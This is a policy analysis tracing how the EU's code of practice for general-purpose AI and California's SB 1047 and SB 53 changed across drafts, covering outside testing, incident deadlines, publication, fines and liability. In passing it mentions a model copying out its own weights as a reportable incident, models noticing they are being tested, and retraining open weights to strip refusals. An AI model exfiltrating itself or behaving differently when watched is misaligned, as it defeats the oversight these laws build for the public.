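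Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle built around it. The comparison fits discrimination well, because a bias in one model may carry over to thousands of products built on it.

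The drafters replied that the risks they had moved were serious but better handled by other rules, including the AI Act's chapters on AI systems and the EU's data protection and online platform laws. They also relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. That is a good legal argument against listing discrimination, because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. It is less convincing for large-scale political manipulation, where a more persuasive model plausibly does more damage.

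The argument that other laws would deal with discrimination is weaker now. The AI Act's high-risk rules were supposed to do so in areas such as hiring and lending, but the Omnibus has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection and equality law still apply, but neither requires model developers to test for bias before release.

The July text addresses part of the criticism. Companies must now follow a structured process in which they list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then determine which are systemic. This is firmer than the March wording because companies must consider the wider range of risks before dismissing them, though they still don't have to treat discrimination as systemic.

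### External evaluation before release

The November draft had the simplest rule, which was that companies "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or other outside evaluators. It listed no exemptions, though the drafters asked for views on when outside testing might be unnecessary. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act itself did not provide for such external tests. Legislators had removed Parliament's requirement for outside experts in 2023, and the Code's drafters were trying to restore a similar one.

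Developers objected that there were too few evaluators, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could in effect become a requirement for approval before release. Other groups wanted stricter testing. As a compromise, the December draft required outside assessors for a risk only when a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or when it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. A company that found no qualified assessor after a "good faith effort" could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

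The March draft was stricter than the December one in some respects. It required companies to ensure an external assessment of every systemic risk they had identified, whether or not they had expertise of their own. It exempted models derived from one that had already passed through the Code's process, for example by compressing it, and models "similarly safe as or safer than" another model on the market. To use the second exemption, a company had to show, among other things, that its model scored no higher than the comparison model on the relevant tests. The December draft's criterion for similarity was much vaguer and depended on what most AI safety researchers would expect.

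A new flagship model nearly always scores higher than its predecessors on something that matters, so this exemption should mainly help smaller and cheaper models. One weakness was that a company could compare its model with one released before 2 May 2025, even if that older model had never gone through the Code's process or been tested by an outsider.

The March draft also made three concessions to developers. The duty would not start until 2 November 2025. A company could reject an evaluator that would not agree to protect its trade secrets, even if this left it with no evaluator. A company that failed to find an evaluator only had to take the extra uncertainty into account when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

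The July text keeps this structure. Companies "will ensure" that qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model unless it is similarly safe or safer, or unless the search for an evaluator fails. The final text is firmer on two points. It drops the November start date, and its example of an adequate search is now a public call lasting 20 business days, up from two weeks in the March draft.

The final text narrows the role of external evaluators. The March draft called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", which could cover whether the company's safeguards work and whether its reasoning is sound. The July text requires only external model evaluations. An evaluator might therefore establish that a model can help with a cyberattack but have no say on whether the company's plan for dealing with this is good enough.

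The March draft also offered outside researchers free credits for using a model after its release, including versions without some of the usual safeguards, and a promise not to retaliate against researchers who followed the rules. The July text keeps free access and extends it to the model's written reasoning where that exists. This reasoning is useful because researchers can sometimes see in it that a model has noticed it is being tested.

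### Whether there are enough evaluators

The argument that there are too few qualified evaluators did more than any other to soften these rules. The drafters reported it in December and March, and in March gave it as their reason for the delay until November 2025. Their notes contain no count of evaluators or estimate of how many the Code would need.

A rough estimate suggests that the need for outside testing is modest. Suppose developers release ten non-exempt models a year, and each needs outside tests for four risks. The March draft gives 20 business days as a sign that evaluators have had enough time. At that length, the 40 tests would take 800 team-days, which four teams working 220 days a year could cover if releases came at even intervals. About 30 public models had passed the Act's compute threshold by April 2025, but that total accumulated over two years and included models that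 would be exempt.

Evaluators with some of the necessary skills already existed. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. METR, a non-profit, was also testing models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the Code, has a section on independent external assessors.

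The shortage of evaluators is probably narrower than the companies suggested. Releases tend to come close together, and developers want results within weeks. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks need specialists who can handle sensitive information, and some of them work for governments that may not want to test every company's model. The March draft also barred evaluators with any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, which could rule out a small firm that earns most of its income from that developer.

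The capacity argument supports a start date some months away and an exception for companies that search for an evaluator and find none. It doesn't support making external evaluation voluntary, because the exception already covers cases where no evaluator is available. A voluntary rule would also prolong the shortage, since few people will start an evaluation firm unless companies are required to hire one. However, a company that offers poor access or strict confidentiality terms could cause its own search to fail, and so qualify for the exception. The AI Office would have to examine the terms of the offer to notice.

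### Key performance indicators

In November the drafters promised numerical indicators of whether a company was meeting its commitments. The December draft contained about 50, all labelled "potential". For example, companies would aim for 80% of their evaluations for the highest risk tier to be state of the art, and for others to have reproduced half of them. Engineers would spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as on the largest non-safety project. Larger companies would devote 10% of research hours to exploratory safety work.

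The drafters deleted all the indicators in March. They explained that many were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet an indicator without serving its purpose. That is true of most of the percentages. A company could raise its share of state-of-the-art evaluations by dropping older tests that were still useful, or reach 10% for safety research by relabelling other work.

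The argument is weaker for indicators that were deadlines. Under the December draft, outside researchers would get access to a released model within 30 days of asking, and companies would publish their reports on a model within five days of release. Both deadlines are hard to game and easy for outsiders to check. The March draft replaced some indicators with qualitative standards, such as evaluations good enough for a major machine learning conference, but it did not include either deadline.

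### Risk thresholds and the decision not to proceed

No version of the Code sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and each company writes its own thresholds. The December draft came closest to a common standard, with risk tiers placed, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final text has no such scale. Two companies that find the same ability in their models can therefore make different decisions and both comply with the Code, unless the AI Office challenges one of them.

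The rules on what a company must do when a model crosses the company's own risk threshold became much clearer after the November draft. Under that draft, companies "will detail" in their safety frameworks the conditions for halting development or release. They could also set conditions for proceeding anyway, including a cost-benefit analysis. A company could thus have judged a risk intolerable and still released the model because it expected large enough profits or benefits to users.

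The December draft dropped the cost-benefit route and softened a clause on outside involvement in companies' decisions. The November draft had required companies to state when their decisions would need input or authorisation from bodies such as the AI Office. The December draft specified that companies only had to disclose whether there was any such involvement, and that the Code did not require it.

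The March draft changed the duty from describing a decision to making one. Companies facing an unacceptable risk "shall take appropriate steps" to reduce it. Keeping the model off the market was one example of such a step, and for a model already on the market the options ended with "otherwise address the systemic risks", which could cover almost any action. The final Code removed most of that leeway in July. Under it, companies "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

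This is the clearest case where the final text is firmer than all three drafts. A company now breaks the commitment if it releases a model against its own finding. But the company also makes that finding, so a developer under commercial pressure has reason to set its thresholds high or interpret its test results favorably.

The July text added two requirements. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and record any failure to follow them. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. The March draft had removed both the regular review of past compliance and the six-monthly cycle after developers complained about paperwork.

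### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the first two drafts added no deadlines. Respondents to the December draft broadly supported incident reporting and wanted the timing made clear. The drafters adapted the scheme that the Act already uses for high-risk AI systems, which gave the March draft these limits for a first report:

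- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity incident, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own
- 10 days for grave physical harm to a person
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The company would then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The July text keeps this timetable but applies the 10-day limit to deaths. The time companies must keep their records rose from 12 months in December to 36 months in March and five years in July.

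Of the six subjects, incident reporting gained most from redrafting. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce than "without undue delay", because a regulator can prove that a report arrived on day nine instead of day five. However, the deadline generally runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its model poorly has more time. Redrafting also removed the separate duty to report near-misses, such as an attack that failed at the last moment. The November draft required companies to report them, the December draft only "encouraged" it, and the March draft required companies to mention them only in a report on an actual serious incident.

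### Publication of safety documents

The publication requirements weakened with each draft. The November draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive details removed. Developers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The December draft allowed "similar documents" instead, such as the system cards that many companies already release with a new model. The March draft required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of systemic risks.

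The July text keeps that condition, but companies publish summaries instead of full documents. They need not publish even a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The AI Office still receives the full versions.

The drafters said they had changed the wording in March "to better align with the AI Act". This reasoning is legally sound, because the Act gives the public no right to see a developer's risk assessment and the Code may not create obligations that the Act lacks. But a company can now argue that publication is unnecessary because the regulator has the document, and an outsider who hasn't seen it can't easily show otherwise. Most leading developers were already publishing something of this kind, but the change will matter if one of them decides to stop.

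### What companies asked for and what they got

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make external evaluation voluntary | Developers among others | Refused, but with exemptions |
| Avoid anything like approval before release | Developers | Met |
| Publish less about each model | Developers | Met in three steps |
| Drop the rule that the AI Office must see the same report the company used internally | Some respondents | Met in December |
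| Allow companies to reject evaluators who will not protect trade secrets | Some stakeholders | Met in March |
| End fixed six-monthly reviews | Many stakeholders, above all developers | Met in March, partly reversed in July |
| Prescribe fewer security measures | Unnamed respondents | Partly met |

The request about approval before release had the largest effect on the AI Office. Under the November draft, companies would have sent it their risk reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", and so before release. From December, the report was due only at release. The July text also lets a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided that it sends an interim one first. The AI Office can use its powers under the Act at any time, but it may now not see the evidence until the public already has the model.

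Respondents objected to the request about internal reports, warning that if the AI Office received the same report that staff used for a decision, company lawyers might insist on approving safety research before anyone wrote it down. The concern is plausible, and a rule that discouraged staff from looking for problems would defeat its own purpose. But without the rule, a company can give its managers one account of the risks and its regulator a more reassuring one, and only a leak or an inspection would reveal the difference.

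The December and March drafts asked companies to reach at least the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is enough to keep out well-funded criminals and disloyal staff but not a determined foreign state. After complaints that the December draft was too prescriptive, the drafters turned its list of specific measures into examples in March. The final text in July dropped the RAND benchmark and lets each company set its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outsiders. However, companies must now adopt the listed measures or others that achieve the same objectives, which gives an inspector more definite things to check.

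### Who signed

The European Commission (2025) opened the finished Code for signature and published a list of signatories. By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others were small firms with no model above the Act's compute threshold, so the safety chapter placed no duties on them.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to other parts of the Code, copyright in particular, and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer signed.

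Meta still has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act, and the Commission has said that companies that do not sign the Code may face more requests for information. The AI Office said that until August 2026 it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not carried out all of them immediately after signing.

In an appendix to the March draft, the drafters recommended reviewing the Code every two years and creating a faster procedure for emergencies, but they left the design of that procedure to others. On a two-year cycle, the first review would fall in mid-2027. The 2026 Omnibus did not change the commitments that companies had signed.

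## California's SB 1047, amended and then vetoed

California's legislature took up frontier AI well over a year before the EU's Code was finished, and tried to combine the functions of a statute and a code in one bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with the backing of the campaign groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the first amended version to 20 March and the tenth to 22 August. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no version became law.

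### A safety certificate before training

Early drafts of the bill required developers to assess a covered model before training it. In the version of 20 March, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it would make a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty weapon, significantly easier to cause. The developer certified its determination under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

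A positive determination exempted the developer from most of the bill's requirements. A developer that could not make one had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and follow all relevant official guidance, industry best practice, and a written safety and security protocol. It also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

On 16 April legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. On 5 June they changed the test from reasonably excluding a hazardous capability to providing "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

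The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that this was a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to claim the exemption but could not train the model before claiming it. The Chamber was right that few developers could have given such an assurance about an untrained model, although they could have claimed the exemption for a model that would be weaker than one known to be harmless. But the bill would not have stopped them from training frontier models altogether, as the Chamber claimed it would. A developer without the exemption could still train a model by adopting the safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

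### The cost floor and the June rewrite

The March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform about as well. By 5 June, amendments had removed the performance test and added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. Removing that test exempted developers that reached the same ability with fewer operations. The cost floor protected small companies, but it would also have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. On Nvidia A100 processors running at their rated speed, 10^26 operations take about 89 million processor-hours, so the bill would have stopped covering a model of that size once the rental price fell below about $1.12 an hour per processor. Processors run below their rated speed in real training, so the price would have had to fall further.

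The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed this problem when it rewrote the bill in June. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains that the Frontier Model Division could change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost floor. If cheap models turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to amend the law.

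The committee accepted the Chamber's complaint about the limited duty exemption, but it responded by abolishing the exemption and applying the safeguards to every covered model, which the Chamber cannot have wanted. It reasoned that a bill based on the dangers of very large models should not exempt some of them entirely.

It also tightened the rule on releasing dangerous models. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the committee thought might mean only that they had to try not to. The amended text used "shall not" instead. Another amendment closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other machines and claim that the copy was an exempt "derivative".

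Some of the June changes weakened the bill. Developers now had to "consider" guidance from the state and the national standards institute instead of implementing it. A duty to take "other reasonable measures" replaced the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee explained the new release ban at some length but gave no reason for dropping the training ban, which had addressed dangers that can arise before release, such as theft of the weights.

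### What changed in August

The largest set of amendments came when the bill left the Assembly's suspense file on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists most of them with the sponsors' reasons. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so this is a supporter's account. The wording on the right below is from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that reached the governor.

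| Subject | Before August | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of precaution | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Lowered |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with fewer tasks | Moved in part |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General | Lowered |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or for an imminent risk | Narrowed |
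| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Injunctions and "any other relief" | Lowered |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if it costs over $10 million | Narrowed |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before use or release | Lowered |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the division | Published with redactions; full copy for the Attorney General on request | Added publication |
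| Rules for auditors | Guidance | Binding regulations | Raised |
| Oversight board | Five members | Nine, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety | Raised |

A list of tests fixed at the start of training would soon be out of date, because a training run can last months and developers devise new tests while it is under way. The amendments therefore let developers record the tests later. This removed little safety content, since the final text still required a testing procedure before training began, and the later record had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

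Losing the Frontier Model Division was more serious. The Government Operations Agency took over three of its tasks, which were updating the thresholds, issuing guidance and making rules for auditors. No one took over its duties to review developers' yearly certifications, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Calvin says the change addressed concerns about excessive overhead. But a lawyer in the Attorney General's office might not recognise a poor evaluation of biological weapons risk, and the nine-member board was responsible for approving regulations and guidance, not for investigating companies.

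The end of the perjury clause mattered much less. As Calvin notes, existing law already dealt with false documents submitted to a public agency.

One August change that he does not list made the bill stricter. In July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that the text did not mention private use, which left companies unsure about models they ran in-house. The final text required developers to complete a safety assessment before using a model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A developer could no longer have used an unassessed model for other in-house work on the ground that no customer had access to it.

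### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

A developer might run every known test of whether its model can help with biological weapons and find nothing, while its own researchers think the tests are too weak to rule the danger out. The developer would not have reasonable assurance that the model is safe, but it may well have taken reasonable care if no better tests exist and a sensible company would not have waited for them. The two standards therefore differ mainly where the science is uncertain, as it often is for frontier models.

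Calvin defends the change by arguing that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. He adds that reasonable care is the most common standard in civil liability law, so courts know how to apply it. Both points are fair, but California's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The bill improved on existing law by letting the state enforce precautions before anyone was injured, and the same package of amendments reduced that power.

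The final text listed factors for courts to consider when judging a developer's care, including the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If every leading developer did poor testing, the comparison would have helped all of them. But the factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found them all careless.

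Legislators also softened the ban on using or releasing a dangerous model, which stayed separate from the duty of care. Before August, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". This shifted the test from what a model was able to do to what was likely to happen, so a developer could rely more heavily on safeguards it had put around a dangerous ability.

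### Fines and injunctions before harm

The June text let the Attorney General seek fines for violations without proving harm, but allowed injunctions, damages and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. By the end of August, the bill allowed fines only where there was harm or an imminent risk, and the clause on injunctions no longer had such a condition.

Under the final text, a violation could have led to a fine if it caused bodily harm to one person or damage to property. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, instead describes fines as following a violation that caused or materially enabled critical harm. A first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later fines 30%. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

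Injunctions were a weak substitute for the lost fines. Calvin notes that California courts grant them only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. To stop a developer that had skipped its safety tests, the Attorney General would have had to show, without any test results, that skipping them threatened such an injury. A developer that lost the case would mostly have had to do what the law already required, so it could have ignored the bill until someone noticed and paid little beyond legal fees.

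### How the audit duty moved

The audit duty changed in nearly every version from June onwards:

- In the text of 5 June, third-party audits were needed only "as appropriate".
- From 20 June, developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, starting in 2028.
- From 3 July, they would instead hire an auditor every year, also starting in 2028.
- From 19 August, the yearly audits would start in 2026, and developers would publish the reports with redactions.

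Only the June version would have allowed an auditor to delay a release. An annual audit might find a serious failure months after the model's public release, and the developer would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

Bringing the start of audits forward by two years was still a gain, even though the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027 and the 2026 audits would have relied on the profession's own best practices. Auditors would have had access to unredacted documents and could have told the Attorney General about a skipped test that no outsider would otherwise have found.

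### Anthropic's fifteen requests

Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes it requested. The letter contains an unusually complete list of requested changes to compare with the final text.

| Request | Result in August |
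|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let another agency only raise the thresholds | Partly met: abolished, but the agency got wider powers |
| Drop uniform pricing for models and computing | Met |
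| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused |
| Stop requiring precise, repeatable tests in advance | Partly met: later, but still repeatable |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Met |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Met |
| Exclude military operations and the catch-all from "critical harm" | Refused |
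| Replace filing of protocols with publication | Met in substance |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly met |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million |
| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage | Partly met: deletion no longer named |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Refused |

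By this count, the legislature met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met six and refused four. Other companies and open-source developers had asked for some of the same changes, so the overlap does not show that Anthropic's letter caused them.

The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. The company was willing to let the state act against a developer that had no protocol, ignored its protocol or misrepresented it, even before any harm occurred. The final text allowed no fine under the bill for failing to write or follow a protocol unless harm or an imminent risk resulted. Its ban on false statements relied on other state laws.

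In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". It still worried about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions and how the new agency rules might shape audits. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable, but complained that the bill's supporters had waited until very late to deal with rules that did little for safety.

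### Should liability after harm do the work?

Anthropic's July letter contains the best-developed case against enforcement before harm. The company argued that nobody yet knows which precautions work. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably choose the wrong rules, and companies would then spend their effort complying with them. It argued that developers know their models best, so the law should let them choose their precautions and hold them liable if a poor choice leads to a catastrophe.

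In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill for a similar reason. They thought the methods for finding and reducing AI risks were too immature to write into law.

This reasoning is persuasive against the March version, which would have required developers to implement guidance that did not yet exist. It was weaker by July, because the June rewrite required developers only to consider the guidance. Developers would have largely decided what their protocols contained, subject to a general standard that can change as knowledge improves.

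Because the science is young, liability is also hard to apply. After a disaster, a court would have to decide what precautions had been reasonable two years earlier, and jurors are no better placed than regulators to judge a disputed test for dangerous capabilities. Jurors would know more about what went wrong, but only after people had died.

Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model's release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $50 million. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $200 million to remove the risk, although the public would gain greatly if it did. Even this limited deterrent assumes that victims could trace the harm to the model, and an attacker has every reason to hide the model's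 role.

Anthropic's own estimates add to the doubt, because they meant the first disaster could come before prescriptive rules did. In August it thought serious misuse could come within one to three years, and that such rules might make sense in two to three.

The argument supports keeping particular tests out of the statute and using a flexible standard of care. It gives no reason to spare a developer from fines for writing no protocol or skipping tests it promised to run, since a regulator can establish either failure without settling any scientific question. Anthropic had been prepared to keep these fines, but the legislature removed them.

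### Startups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, argued that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and liable to change, and that they would burden startups. The agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum could have changed only through a new law or an inflation adjustment. A company spending $5 million on training would therefore have stayed outside the bill whatever the agency decided. Few startups spend $100 million on a single training run, and those that do can afford to write a safety protocol.

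The bill might still have hurt startups indirectly if it had led a large developer to stop giving its models away. Meta, which released its model weights for anyone to download, argued that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024).

Some of the alarm came from the early shutdown clause, which many open-source developers read as requiring a kill switch in every copy of a model. A developer can't switch off a model running on someone else's computer. The June amendments removed the basis for this objection by excluding copies outside the developer's control.

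Further training posed a harder problem, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can use it to remove the model's refusals. The Assembly privacy committee showed how little training this may take. It cited leaked figures, which it treated with caution, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety given how much others could retrain it.

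Unlike a company that keeps its weights private, a company that publishes them cannot monitor its users or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. The same duty of care would therefore have been much harder for it to satisfy. The bill did burden open release of the most capable models, as its critics said, but the burden came from a real difference in risk. If a model can help make a weapon once someone retrains it to remove its safeguards, publishing the weights gives that help to everyone who can do the retraining.

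In August 2024 the burden was still in the future, because training Meta's largest open model had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. The August amendments also made the original developer responsible only for harms its model had caused or materially enabled, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

The wording of that last concession may have gone too far. The final definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy whose safeguards someone removed for a few hundred dollars, which is the case that worried the committee. This exclusion was probably a mistake, because the bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications. A court might also have held that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

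### State or federal law

OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, after the main amendments. According to Fortune (2024), the company wanted the federal government to regulate AI and warned that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision. He also pointed out that a developer could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters, because it would apply to companies doing business in the state. The bill's final definition of a developer does not require being based in California.

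The argument for federal law is stronger than the threat that companies would leave California. Weapons of mass destruction are a national concern, and one federal agency could gather more expertise than fifty states. Anthropic agreed in principle that Congress might be the best place for such rules, but doubted that it would act in time. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was among the bill's opponents in Congress and called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her criticism would have been more persuasive if a federal bill had had a realistic chance of passing.

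### The veto

Newsom's veto message of 29 September objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". These reasons had little to do with the August concessions.

Newsom faulted the bill for leaving out small models, and the amendments had made it more open to this criticism. The March version would have covered a cheaper model that performed as well as a large one, but by June legislators had removed that test and added the cost floor. In August they added a second cost floor for fine-tuning. These changes addressed fears that the bill would hurt small companies.

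He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions", whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument against the EU's model rules. Every version of SB 1047 regulated models rather than uses, so no amendment had addressed this. But the objection overstates what the final text required for ordinary products. Developers would have had to look for critical harms, but they would have had no extra duties if someone used their model to summarise emails.

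The veto message called for rules that could adapt to evidence about what AI systems can do. The bill partly met this demand, since the June amendments would have let the state revise the computing threshold every year. But the August amendments had removed the specialised office that would have followed the technology most closely.

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. The legislature had just removed most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm, in response to companies' objections. Newsom's stated position was closer to the July version of the bill than to the one he vetoed.

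Newsom's veto message cannot show whether he would have signed a different version of the bill. Major developers, investors and senior figures in his own party had pressed him to veto it, and a stricter bill would have faced at least as much opposition. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to propose a framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, a transparency bill.

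## California's SB 53, the transparency law that followed

Newsom signed Wiener's second frontier AI bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report certain incidents to the state. It contains no general duty of care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

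Wiener had dropped SB 1047's safety standard before the detailed drafting of SB 53 began. SB 53 then gained provisions until mid-July 2025 and lost many of them between 29 August and 5 September.

### "Trust but verify"

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. They published their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), quotes it at length as the basis for Wiener's bill.

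The group called its approach "trust but verify". The state would let developers choose their own precautions but require them to disclose what they know about their models' risks. The report cited as a warning the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

Verification was necessary because developers can disclose only what they know, and the group thought they could not fully understand their models' risks on their own. It recommended assessment by outsiders, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers and have no commercial ties to it. It also wanted a system for reporting incidents that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested wider protection for whistleblowers because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

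The group thought that if legislators used computing power to set a law's scope, it would work best as a first filter. It cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies can build influential and risky models.

### How the bill grew

SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It began as a narrow bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May.

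Wiener added the safety provisions on 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the working group's report "perhaps gave the green light". The new text required large developers to publish safety protocols and reports on each model, and to tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it left the size of the fines blank.

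The Assembly privacy committee filled that gap and made the bill stricter in other ways. It added annual outside audits starting in 2030. It also required developers to state what level of dangerous ability would trigger precautions, and to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached that level. If an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One amendment narrowed the bill by exempting developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

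The table compares the text after these amendments with the final law.

| Subject | Text of 17 July | Final law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Deleted |
| Revenue floor for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million, including affiliates | Narrowed |
| Developers below the floor | No duties | Basic facts about each model, incident reports, whistleblower rules | Added |
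| Models covered by the main duties | All of a large developer's foundation models | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Narrowed |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury | Narrowed |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable | Deleted |
| Safety framework | Write, implement and publish | Also "comply with", and review yearly | Raised |
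| Risk assessments of in-house use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence | Moved |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million | Lowered for the worst violations, raised for most others |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents | Narrowed |
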